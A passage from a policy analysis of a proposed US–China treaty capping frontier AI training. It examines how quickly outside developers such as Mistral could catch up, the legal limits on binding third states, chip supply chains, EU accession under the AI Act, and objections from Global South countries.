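| 5 | 2×10<sup>24</sup> | $1.2 million | 6.4×10<sup>22</sup> | $36,000 |

The rental figures assume $2 per H100-hour, as before, and cover only the final training run. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add a great deal to the cost. The last figure in the table is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a fast rate over five years.

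Comparisons of past models don't establish which rate is right. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, which implies a rate of at least 2.8-fold a year. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. That suggests a rate far faster than sixfold a year, but Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative. If xAI trained Grok 4 inefficiently, the difference in compute mostly reflects that inefficiency.

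The treaty could also slow the decline in the compute needed to match a given model. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes train on their models' answers, and researchers everywhere need chips to test new ideas. Limits on research and chips in the United States and China would reduce the supply of all three. If the compute needed then fell by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of three, matching the original model after five years would still take about 6.6×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than thirty times as much as at the faster rate.

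A compute threshold lowered to keep pace would cover many harmless models along with the dangerous ones, and governments outside the agreement would have to do most of the work of checking them. Epoch AI warns that rules based on compute thresholds will have to cope with a large number of models unless the thresholds rise over time.

### Rented chips abroad

A developer does not need to own chips. Suppose that three years after the agreement, a company in Singapore wants to match the 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the company needs 1.9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which 10,000 H100s rented from a Malaysian operator could supply in about three weeks. If neither Singapore nor Malaysia had joined, no party to the agreement would have authority over the company or the site.

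Washington would have more influence over an American operator, which it could require to identify its customers and report large jobs, wherever the chips were. Belfield suggests that the largest data centres send auditors detailed but anonymised usage reports, which would show that a big run was under way without revealing its contents. Such reporting would work fairly well at first, since five American companies own most of the world's leading AI chips. It would work less well as other operators expanded, or if customers learned to split a run among several operators.

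### How long would two states have?

Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect a US–China agreement to last a couple of years without global enforcement, roughly four times as long.

Mistral's hardware allows a rough check. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, Gerke reports in *Large 4*. The company has not said how long training took, but 100 days would come to about 8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s at the speed that Scher and his co-authors assume. A run of that size would fall below a notification threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

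With the same chips and the same 100 days, Mistral could match the 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model after about 20 months if the compute requirement fell threefold each year, 12 months if it fell sixfold, or four and a half years if it fell by a factor of 1.5. The estimate of a couple of years looks reasonable, but it could easily be too long, since Mistral is unlikely to keep the same cluster after raising €3 billion in September, according to news.at.

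The value of a two-year pause depends on how the two governments use it. Two years could be enough time to bring in other states or to improve safety research. But Scher and his co-authors admit that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence. If superintelligence is ten years away, a two-year pause that ends when a new competitor emerges might achieve very little.

The prospect of a third developer could also lead a party to leave the agreement. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a party to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a likely example of such a change is an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. But the article applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and they could hardly claim not to have foreseen this one. The drafters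 would do better to write a specific exit or review clause for it.

### What the parties may ask of others

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot bind outside states without their consent, and Article 35 requires them to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. France and the United States have never joined the convention, but the rule is older than the convention and still applies to them. In 1932 an international court held that a clause in the Treaty of Versailles did not bind Switzerland beyond what it had accepted.

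Washington and Beijing could not forbid the French company Mistral to train a model, but they could promise each other to refuse chips, cloud services or investment to any developer that exceeded their limits. That promise would bind only the two of them, though it would also affect France.

The UN Security Council is the main exception, because all UN members must carry out its binding decisions. In 2004 it used this power to make every state adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France). The Council might impose limits on the United Arab Emirates, but France could veto limits on the French company Mistral.

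### Inducements and sanctions

Access to chips and American models might win over states with no frontier developer, but it would appeal less to France. Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that some customers cannot get full access to closed models for defending their networks, and that his company gives them a model they own. Mistral also signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January. Relying on access to American models would make France dependent in the way Mistral's customers are trying to avoid. France might value a seat on the body that sets the limits more, along with equal limits for American and Chinese companies.

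If inducements failed, the two powers could impose sanctions. A state may generally stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice took that view of the American embargo on Nicaragua, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans but allow exceptions for security. Sanctions that punish companies in third countries are more controversial, and the European Union has had a law against complying with some of them since 1996.

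The economic cost might limit sanctions more than the law does. The United States and China could badly damage a small economy at little cost to themselves. But sanctions on France would mean a trade dispute with the whole European Union, which negotiates trade as a bloc and is one of the largest markets for both countries. Neither government seems likely to accept that cost over one training run unless it already believed the danger was severe.

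### Force

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except in self-defence if an armed attack occurs or when the Security Council authorises it. Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers also accept self-defence before an attack, but a government would have to show that the attack was imminent and that only force would stop it. A forecast that a model might become dangerous next year would not meet that standard.

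The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel said it was acting in self-defence before Iraq could build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

A treaty clause allowing "protective actions" would not change the law for countries outside the treaty. The parties might agree not to retaliate against each other, but they cannot give up another country's right not to be attacked. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations also prevail over their obligations under any other treaty.

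Illegality does not always prevent an attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without the UN Security Council's authority. But nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in France, which has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO. A threat of attack would be credible only against weaker states, so it would do least to deter the outside developer closest to the frontier.

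### Who controls the supply of chips?

Supporters of a two-state agreement can reply that no outsider can build frontier models without chips, which very few companies make. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. On that measure, AI chips should be easier to control than the equipment for building nuclear weapons.

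The difficulty is that most of these companies are in neither the United States nor China.

| Place | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory |
| Japan | Several companies make essential chemicals and production equipment |

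Stanford HAI notes that the United States has one leading memory maker, Micron, and that TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025. Washington also claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers use American tools or software, which gives it influence over all four places. But it still needed their governments' help to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The United States announced its controls in October 2022, but Japan's took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September.

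Getting the same governments to enforce a US–China agreement could be harder. They would be restricting sales to friendly countries, including France, under rules written partly by Beijing. Taiwan is the most difficult case because China regards it as part of its territory. Taipei is unlikely to accept a system that gave China a say over its chip exports, and China would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Taiwan did join the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", so the two sides might agree on how to describe its status, but Taipei would still have the same reason to refuse.

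Some suppliers also have a financial interest in Mistral. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the company in September 2025, and Samsung led the funding round that Mistral completed a year later, news.at reports. These investments give two powerful companies a reason to lobby against cutting Mistral off, though they don't oblige the Dutch or South Korean government to protect it.

Export controls would also not affect chips already delivered. If the 18% of computing power outside the United States and China applies to Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents, other countries host roughly three million. This estimate combines figures from different counts, American companies own some of those chips, and many are in small clusters. But 100,000 H100s, about 3% of that stock, could complete a training run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two months.

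Supply controls would therefore work slowly, by keeping outsiders from expanding or replacing their equipment. That could still make a difference if the threshold stayed high and algorithms improved slowly. Even this would require the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to cooperate from the start, although none of them would have helped draft the US–China agreement.

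## Would the European Union accept it?

A US–China agreement would need the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, and France, where the AI company Mistral is based. Both belong to the European Union (EU), whose 27 member states share one AI law and negotiate many treaties as a bloc. They could object that they had no part in the drafting, that the text conflicts with their law, or that their procedures keep them from joining quickly.

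### No seat in the talks

European governments said very little in public about the US–China talks on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, no European leader applauded and the European Commission, the EU's executive, kept silent, according to The Business Times' *No seat, no cards at the table*. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, complained that the two powers were negotiating Europe's access to critical materials in a channel where it "has no seat". She added that Europe was "non-existent" as a dialogue partner in debates about AI.

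She is right about the bilateral talks, which only the two governments attend. But her phrase is too strong as a description of AI diplomacy in general, because the EU has signed an AI treaty alongside the United States.

European governments protested more openly in November, when Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, but their objections concerned Ukraine. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said a "Yalta-style format" would not bring peace, referring to the 1945 conference where three powers settled Europe's future. Sweden's EU minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, opposed talks on European security without Europe. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said the world's three largest powers were really the United States, China and the EU. Infobae's *Europa recibió con escepticismo la cumbre de Trump, Xi y Putin* (2026) collected these remarks and reported that a Commission spokesman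 declined to discuss the three leaders' statement in detail.

That statement did not cover AI either. Τα Νέα's *Σύνοδος APEC* (2026) lists the statement's subjects as energy supplies, UN reform, limits on the powers of the International Criminal Court, and nuclear disarmament. Governments that insist on a place in talks about their security would probably also want one in talks about a treaty that sent foreign inspectors into their data centres. It is harder to judge how firmly they would insist, because the war in Ukraine is on the EU's border, while the AI talks have so far produced little to object to.

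In her annual address on 16 September, a week before the Washington summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen set out a separate European effort. She offered to bring the leading AI developers together to discuss how the EU could support a slowdown. She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing and verifying models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) calls these countries "like-minded partners", a description that hardly fits China. Von der Leyen believes the AI Act puts the EU "in a position to help shape global efforts", according to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026), but a finished US–China text would leave the EU much less to shape.

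### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this threshold. The developer may argue that the model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

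These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to withdraw models from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, a fine of $1 billion was needed to deter the forbidden run. A 3% fine reaches that amount once a company's annual turnover passes about $33 billion.

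The table compares the Act with two possible US–China texts. The middle row uses the rough estimate for Mistral Large 4.

| Training run | EU AI Act | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Notice above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed, with basic documentation | Forbidden | Not covered |
| 8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Allowed, with notice, testing and incident reports | Forbidden | Not covered |
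| 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | The same duties | Forbidden | Allowed, with notice and inspection |

The Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, wherever it trained them. It largely exempts research and development before that point, and it excludes military and national security uses altogether. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own researchers with few duties under European law, but a treaty on training would cover that model.

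### A treaty stricter than the Act

If the United States and China adopted the ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the EU joined, the treaty would bind EU institutions and member states and prevail over ordinary EU laws, including the AI Act. The EU would still need a new law to carry it out, because the Commission has no general power to stop a company from training a model it has not released.

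Industrial policy would be a bigger obstacle than law. In September von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major shift from 2025. Her remark suggested that Europe might accept limits fairly easily. But by 30 November she was saying that Europe needed to "speed up" in building frontier models and that access to the best ones was a question of geopolitical power, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

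The EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", large computing sites where companies could train advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each site. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, one site could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours. Under the draft by Scher et al., American and Chinese inspectors would monitor the site, and it could never be used to train the advanced models the EU had built it for.

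In a blueprint with ambitions for 2030, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, has proposed raising Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15%. That is three times the share the Europe 2031 scenario assumes for 2031. A treaty that also froze chip production would end the attempt to raise Europe's share.

A higher cap would be much easier to accept. If the limit were 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Mistral could use about six times the computation estimated for Large 4 before reaching it. Europe, like China, would gain time to catch up.

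### A treaty weaker on fundamental rights

A short text about cyberattacks and loss of control could leave out much of what the AI Act covers. For instance, the Act bans social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment) and counts some breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents. If a hiring system rejected thousands of applicants because of their ethnic origin, its provider might have to report this in Europe, but a US–China channel for serious physical or economic harm would probably not require a warning.

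The omission alone would not prevent the EU from joining. It could ratify the treaty and keep its own stricter rules, as long as the treaty set a minimum standard. The EU would have difficulty accepting a clause such as "no party may require further tests of a model that the American or Chinese institute has approved", because the Commission could then no longer insist on its own evaluation before a model reached European customers.

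A treaty can override the AI Act but not the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Before the EU joins a treaty, the Parliament, the Council (where the member governments vote), the Commission or any member state may ask the Court of Justice whether the treaty is compatible with EU law. If the Court rules that it is not, the EU cannot join unless the parties amend the text or the EU changes its founding treaties. The Parliament used this procedure in November 2014 against an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data. In July 2017 the Court found that parts of the agreement violated the Charter, and the two sides had to renegotiate.

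Inspections could raise a similar problem. Scher and his co-authors would give inspectors supervised access to the training data for some runs, and training data often contains personal information. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data. European governments would find it easier to let Chinese inspectors count chips and measure electricity than to let them read training data.

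Wording on human control should cause less trouble. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that, in a message on 3 December, von der Leyen called for clear rules and for keeping control in people's hands, a phrase close to Xi's own. European negotiators might still want to define human control. Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output and stop it. The promise Bessent described in November, that humans would be "involved" in military decisions, would not guarantee that ability, although the Act does not apply to weapons.

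### How the EU joins a treaty

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU joins international agreements. The Commission usually recommends opening talks, and the Council authorises them and can give the negotiators instructions. Once the text is ready, the Council approves signature. If the Parliament then consents, the Council concludes the treaty, the EU's equivalent of ratification. The Council normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

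The Parliament must consent when a treaty covers a field in which it makes laws jointly with the Council, as it did with the AI Act. It cannot amend the text, but it has used its veto to force changes. In February 2010 it rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank-transfer data, and five months later it approved a revised version. In 2012 it rejected a treaty on counterfeit goods that the EU had helped to negotiate. Members would have even less reason to defend a US–China draft in which they had played no part.

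How the EU would join depends on what the treaty covers. If it dealt only with models on the EU market, the EU could probably join by itself. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so a treaty that opened military data centres to inspection would probably need ratification by all 27 as well. If each state had a 98% chance of ratifying within two years, and they decided independently, the chance of all 27 doing so would be 58%. The trade agreement that the EU and Canada signed in 2016 is still waiting for full ratification, according to Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi*.

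The EU can avoid some of this delay. It has applied most of the Canadian agreement provisionally since 2017, because the trade provisions fall within its own powers. It also ratified the Paris Agreement in October 2016, ten months after negotiators adopted it and before most member states had finished their own procedures. An AI treaty could move at that speed if the public and national governments thought it urgent, but it could take several years if it were challenged in the Court of Justice.

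The Paris Agreement allowed organisations such as the EU to join, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is open only to states. If an AI treaty copied the NPT's rule, the EU's 27 member states would have to join separately. They would need the EU's authorisation for anything that altered the AI Act, because only the EU may conclude treaties that could affect its common rules.

Later changes to a threshold could also come faster than European law can adopt them. In both treaty drafts, emergency changes lapse after 30 days without the treaty council's approval. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, but the Parliament and the Council of the EU have at least three months to object. An unapproved emergency limit would therefore lapse before it took effect in Europe, unless the EU had already passed a law giving such decisions immediate force.

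### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Europeans already have an AI treaty they helped write. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were among those that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

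The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It was not in force a year after it opened for signature. The EU authorised its negotiators in November 2022, so even reaching signature took nearly two years.

The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. Each party can apply the convention's rules to private companies directly or deal with them in some other way. The convention has no compute threshold, no limit on training and no inspectors.

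A US–China limit on training would overlap very little with the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the EU could belong to both. The US–China text could also borrow the convention's language on rights, which the United States has already signed, although China might refuse it. The convention's flexible treatment of companies would be a poor model for a training cap, which has to bind them.

### What each side could withhold

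ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines gives the Netherlands influence over any treaty that restricts chip supplies. According to Adevărul, the economist Jean Tirole wants Europe to build more of its technology industry around ASML, to gain bargaining power through control of part of the semiconductor chain. But the Netherlands, not the EU, licenses ASML's exports, and the company makes the machines' light source in California. If the Dutch withheld machines to win Europe a seat in the negotiations, they would damage one of their largest companies and invite American retaliation. Europe would do better to use ASML's position as a reason to include the Dutch from the start.

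Access to the EU's market of about 450 million people is a more familiar form of leverage. American companies already follow some European rules to keep that access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, have signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta refused. Withdrawing a model from the market would also hurt the European companies that rely on that model.

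Adevărul summarises a Bloomberg column in which Lionel Laurent says that Amazon and other companies control 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that the EU would be powerless without American models. If the United States guaranteed treaty members access to such models, Europe would lose a great deal by staying out. Von der Leyen warned on 30 November that if Europe relied on foreign AI, others would decide what it could get.

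Europe also depends on China, which supplies more than 80% of many of its critical raw materials, according to von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026). She also argued that China needs European customers because demand at home is weak, and the EU buys about €1 billion more from China each day than it sells there. Beijing would have a commercial reason to avoid a long quarrel over AI, although it could also use its raw materials to pressure individual governments.

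An opinion article in The Brussels Times argued that Europe's rules lack leverage. According to the article, the AI Act already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds, but neither Washington nor Beijing wants to use them, so Brussels may end up regulating only its own use of products it does not make. The argument is persuasive about Europe's chances of helping to draft a text, but less so about what happens afterwards, because only French or EU law could restrain Mistral. Europe's consent therefore matters more than its small share of the world's chips suggests.

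### Why Europe might join anyway

European governments have accepted a great-power text before. The EU supported the Copenhagen climate accord even though no European leader helped settle its final points. The EU had wanted a binding treaty but judged a weak accord better than none.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. Von der Leyen has endorsed slowing frontier development, and in September eight member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Most of the danger she described would come from American or Chinese laboratories, and a treaty could cover their training, most of which the AI Act cannot reach. The EU would also receive incident warnings and perhaps test results, while most of the restraint would fall on companies elsewhere.

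But von der Leyen does not speak for the EU's 27 governments. Their leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI only in November, in Dublin, where they heard from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of AI's dangers. The talks were mainly about how Europe could keep up with the United States and China, according to cash.ch's *Von der Leyen*, though they also covered safety. The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. A government that wanted to support Mistral might see a cap as a way for the United States and China to protect their lead, even if the Commission saw it as a safety measure.

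### The terms that would decide it

The EU would probably join a limited text on incidents and testing if one clause let organisations join and another let parties keep stricter rules. Washington and Beijing would give up little by accepting both. European officials could help with the details, because the Commission's code already sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

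A cap on training would require harder concessions. Europe would want a vote on the thresholds, limits high enough for the gigafactories to do useful work, and a guaranteed supply of chips up to those limits. It might also ask for inspections modeled on the arrangement that ended the Euratom dispute in the 1960s, with the EU's AI Office checking European sites and an international body auditing the office's work.

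The EU's vote would probably be the hardest to win. The two-member council that Scher and his co-authors propose would have no European member. The fifteen-member council in the website draft would give France a permanent seat, but Germany and the Netherlands would have to compete for temporary ones, and the EU would have none. Washington and Beijing could add an EU seat, but other regions would then ask for the same.

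If the two powers refused to share control, the EU could write similar limits into its own law without joining the treaty. That would restrain Mistral while the law lasted. But the EU could raise the limits whenever it chose, and neither power would have a legal right under the treaty to object.

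## Would the Global South accept it?

The Global South cannot join a treaty as a single party, as the European Union can. The Group of 77 (G77), the main alliance of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members. They include India, which has 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons, and Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people.

Developing countries' joint positions on AI are broad. A G77 summit in Havana in 2023 rejected "technological monopolies" that hold developing countries back. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats AI mainly as a tool for development. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, including Brazil, India and China, called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. Governments that signed these texts would probably object to a treaty that the US and China wrote alone, but none of the texts sets out what limits on frontier training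 they would accept.

### What different states want

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, sort developing countries by what they can do with AI and what they want from it. Both work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and they describe China's role favourably. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the priorities they describe.

| Type | Examples | Main aim | What might win support for a US–China text |
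|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | AI for farming, health and schools | Access to models and computing power |
| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Flexible rules that fit several outside systems | Freedom to keep buying from both powers |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia | Their own computing power and a say in the rules | A vote on thresholds and room to build |
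| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Workable rules, usually borrowed from elsewhere | Help in applying the treaty |

Cai and Guan doubt that Global South countries will form a "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect loose coalitions on particular issues, such as the price of computing power. Washington and Beijing could therefore win over some of these governments without satisfying all of them, but no single negotiator could agree on behalf of the whole group.

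Many Global South governments put capacity ahead of safety. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group consulted before a July 2026 UN meeting on AI that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Cai and Guan also find that many developing countries care more about crop warnings and public health than about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

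Some governments want both more computing power and controls on frontier models. Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed the September call for control of frontier models, which asked for mandatory testing and for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. The UAE is also building one of the world's largest computing sites, and a government can seek more chips for itself while supporting inspections of other countries' laboratories.

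### Left out of the drafting

India did not sign that call and is not part of the US–China talks. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an essay in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, warned that the two powers might define "incident" or "capability threshold" themselves and then present their definitions to the world as fact. The essay is not government policy, but it reports that India has consistently argued against using governance to freeze the gap in capability.

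A treaty's definitions determine whose problems it covers. Suppose the US and China define an incident as an AI system escaping control or shutting down critical infrastructure. If an imported model then wrongly denied drought payments to 200,000 Kenyan farmers, Kenya might regard this as its worst AI failure ever, but the treaty would not require anyone to report it.

States that don't help write the first draft can still change a treaty, as Mexico and Sweden did with the NPT. But the American and Soviet drafters protected the core articles, and in an AI treaty the definitions would be among them. Cai and Guan add that developing countries have the most influence in forums that make non-binding decisions, such as the UN General Assembly, and the least over rules with real force, such as export controls. A binding US–China text would continue that pattern.

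The complaint is weaker against the incident channel, because two rivals need a way to prevent misunderstandings between themselves and the 191 other governments do not have to approve it. The complaint becomes serious once the two want definitions they agreed on privately to bind everyone.

The Tribune's essay recommended that India act before that happens. It argued that competition for markets would limit collusion between Washington and Beijing and give countries like India some leverage. The advice is practical because the two governments have not yet agreed on a threshold.

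### "Nuclear apartheid"

In 1967, while the NPT was still being negotiated, India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries with civil nuclear programmes could tolerate an "apartheid" in weapons but not in peaceful development. The treaty then defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first did so in 1974, so the definition permanently excluded it from the privileged group.

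Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made this case more fully in a 1998 article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid", a few months after India had tested five more nuclear devices. He argued that the five recognised nuclear powers still treated the weapons as necessary for their own security. In 1995 the NPT's parties had extended the treaty indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament. If the weapons made those five states safer, Singh saw no reason why India should be less entitled to them. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all.

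Brazil had a similar complaint. In the early 1970s its ambassador in Washington, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, described the NPT as part of a "freezing of world power".

"Apartheid" is a fair description of the council in Scher et al.'s draft treaty, on which the United States and China would at first hold the only seats. It is a much less fair description of the limit on training. A ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would apply to the United States and China too, so it would treat countries more equally than the NPT does, although those two would start with the best existing models and most of the chips.

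The distinction that Trivedi was willing to accept also doesn't hold for AI. Nuclear weapons have no civilian use, so a state could give them up and keep its reactors. But the same general-purpose AI model can diagnose crop disease and help someone break into a bank, and a ban on training it would stop both. By late 2025, India's national AI programme had secured about 38,000 advanced chips for researchers and companies. If a quarter of them matched an H100 and worked together, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 30 hours, so a ban on training at that scale would make India give up something it could already do.

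Still, the nuclear record suggests that governments will join a treaty they consider unfair. India and Brazil abstained when the General Assembly voted on the NPT in 1968. Brazil joined 30 years later, and nearly every other developing country eventually joined too, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have. Most of those that joined had no plan to build a bomb and wanted to be sure that their neighbours would not build one either. Most of them would likewise give up little by accepting a high limit on AI training.

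India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its 1974 test the main suppliers restricted nuclear trade with it. They did not exempt it until 2008. But India got the exemption without joining the treaty, so a country with a large enough market may eventually win its own terms.

Developing countries have also accepted limits they wrote themselves. Latin American governments agreed in 1967, before the NPT, to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. Their example suggests that developing countries resent unequal terms and outside authorship more than the limits themselves.

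### Limits without benefits

A state that promises not to train large models will want to know what it gets in return. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on representation, and that developing countries need to be able to test models, build datasets and get computing power. About 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in rich ones. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total, although these counts don't reflect size.

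Recent American policy gives these countries reason to doubt promises of access. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that in June a Commerce Department order cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. At about the same time, G7 leaders were discussing access to American models for "trusted partners." If a health ministry in Ghana had built an advice line for clinics on one of the two Anthropic models, it would have lost the service overnight.

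A training limit would not by itself remove existing models. If a current model can forecast floods well enough, a government loses little when developers stop building larger ones. The loss is greater if useful services in languages such as Hausa or Quechua depend on better and cheaper future models, because a halt lasting decades would delay those services for a long time.

A treaty could make computing cheaper or more expensive in poorer countries, depending on what it limits. If American and Chinese companies stopped their largest training runs, they might free chips for running models, which could lower prices. If the treaty also froze chip production, rich buyers would probably outbid everyone else for the available chips. Developing countries would therefore have good reason to accept limits on training more readily than limits on making chips.

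### Enforcement against weaker states

The United States already restricts computing power in several of these countries. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the chip rule it had announced earlier that week. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* and an earlier BIS press release (2026) both give the rule's purpose as preventing anyone from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Neither names the countries affected.

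According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An exporter could therefore send 10,000 chips to an American cloud company in São Paulo without a licence, but would need one to supply a Brazilian university in the same city.

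A separate part of the rule applies worldwide and requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a threshold amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 78 days to complete a 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run, so a Chinese company could still train a fairly large model on rented chips without exceeding the threshold.

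BIS had evidence for its choice of countries. As Chinese companies turned to renting chips abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. He calls Brazil "the outlier" and suggests its loose rules on disclosing who owns a company may explain its place on the list.

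Officials have wide discretion under the rule. They decide each application separately and consider how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Terms can change quickly. BIS eased its controls on the UAE in July, but the November rule requires licences for chips going there unless only preapproved organisations are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

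Some details of the rule are not final. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also limits Chinese companies more directly than it limits Malaysia. But it supports the fear that weaker states will bear much of the burden of enforcement in a dispute between stronger ones.

A US–China treaty could make the Global South's position better or worse. It could replace case-by-case chip licences with published conditions, so that a Brazilian university that met them would have a right to its chips. Or Beijing could join Washington in policing other countries, which would leave Malaysia with nobody to appeal to. A clause permitting attacks on data centres would make the second outcome worse.

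### Pax Silica

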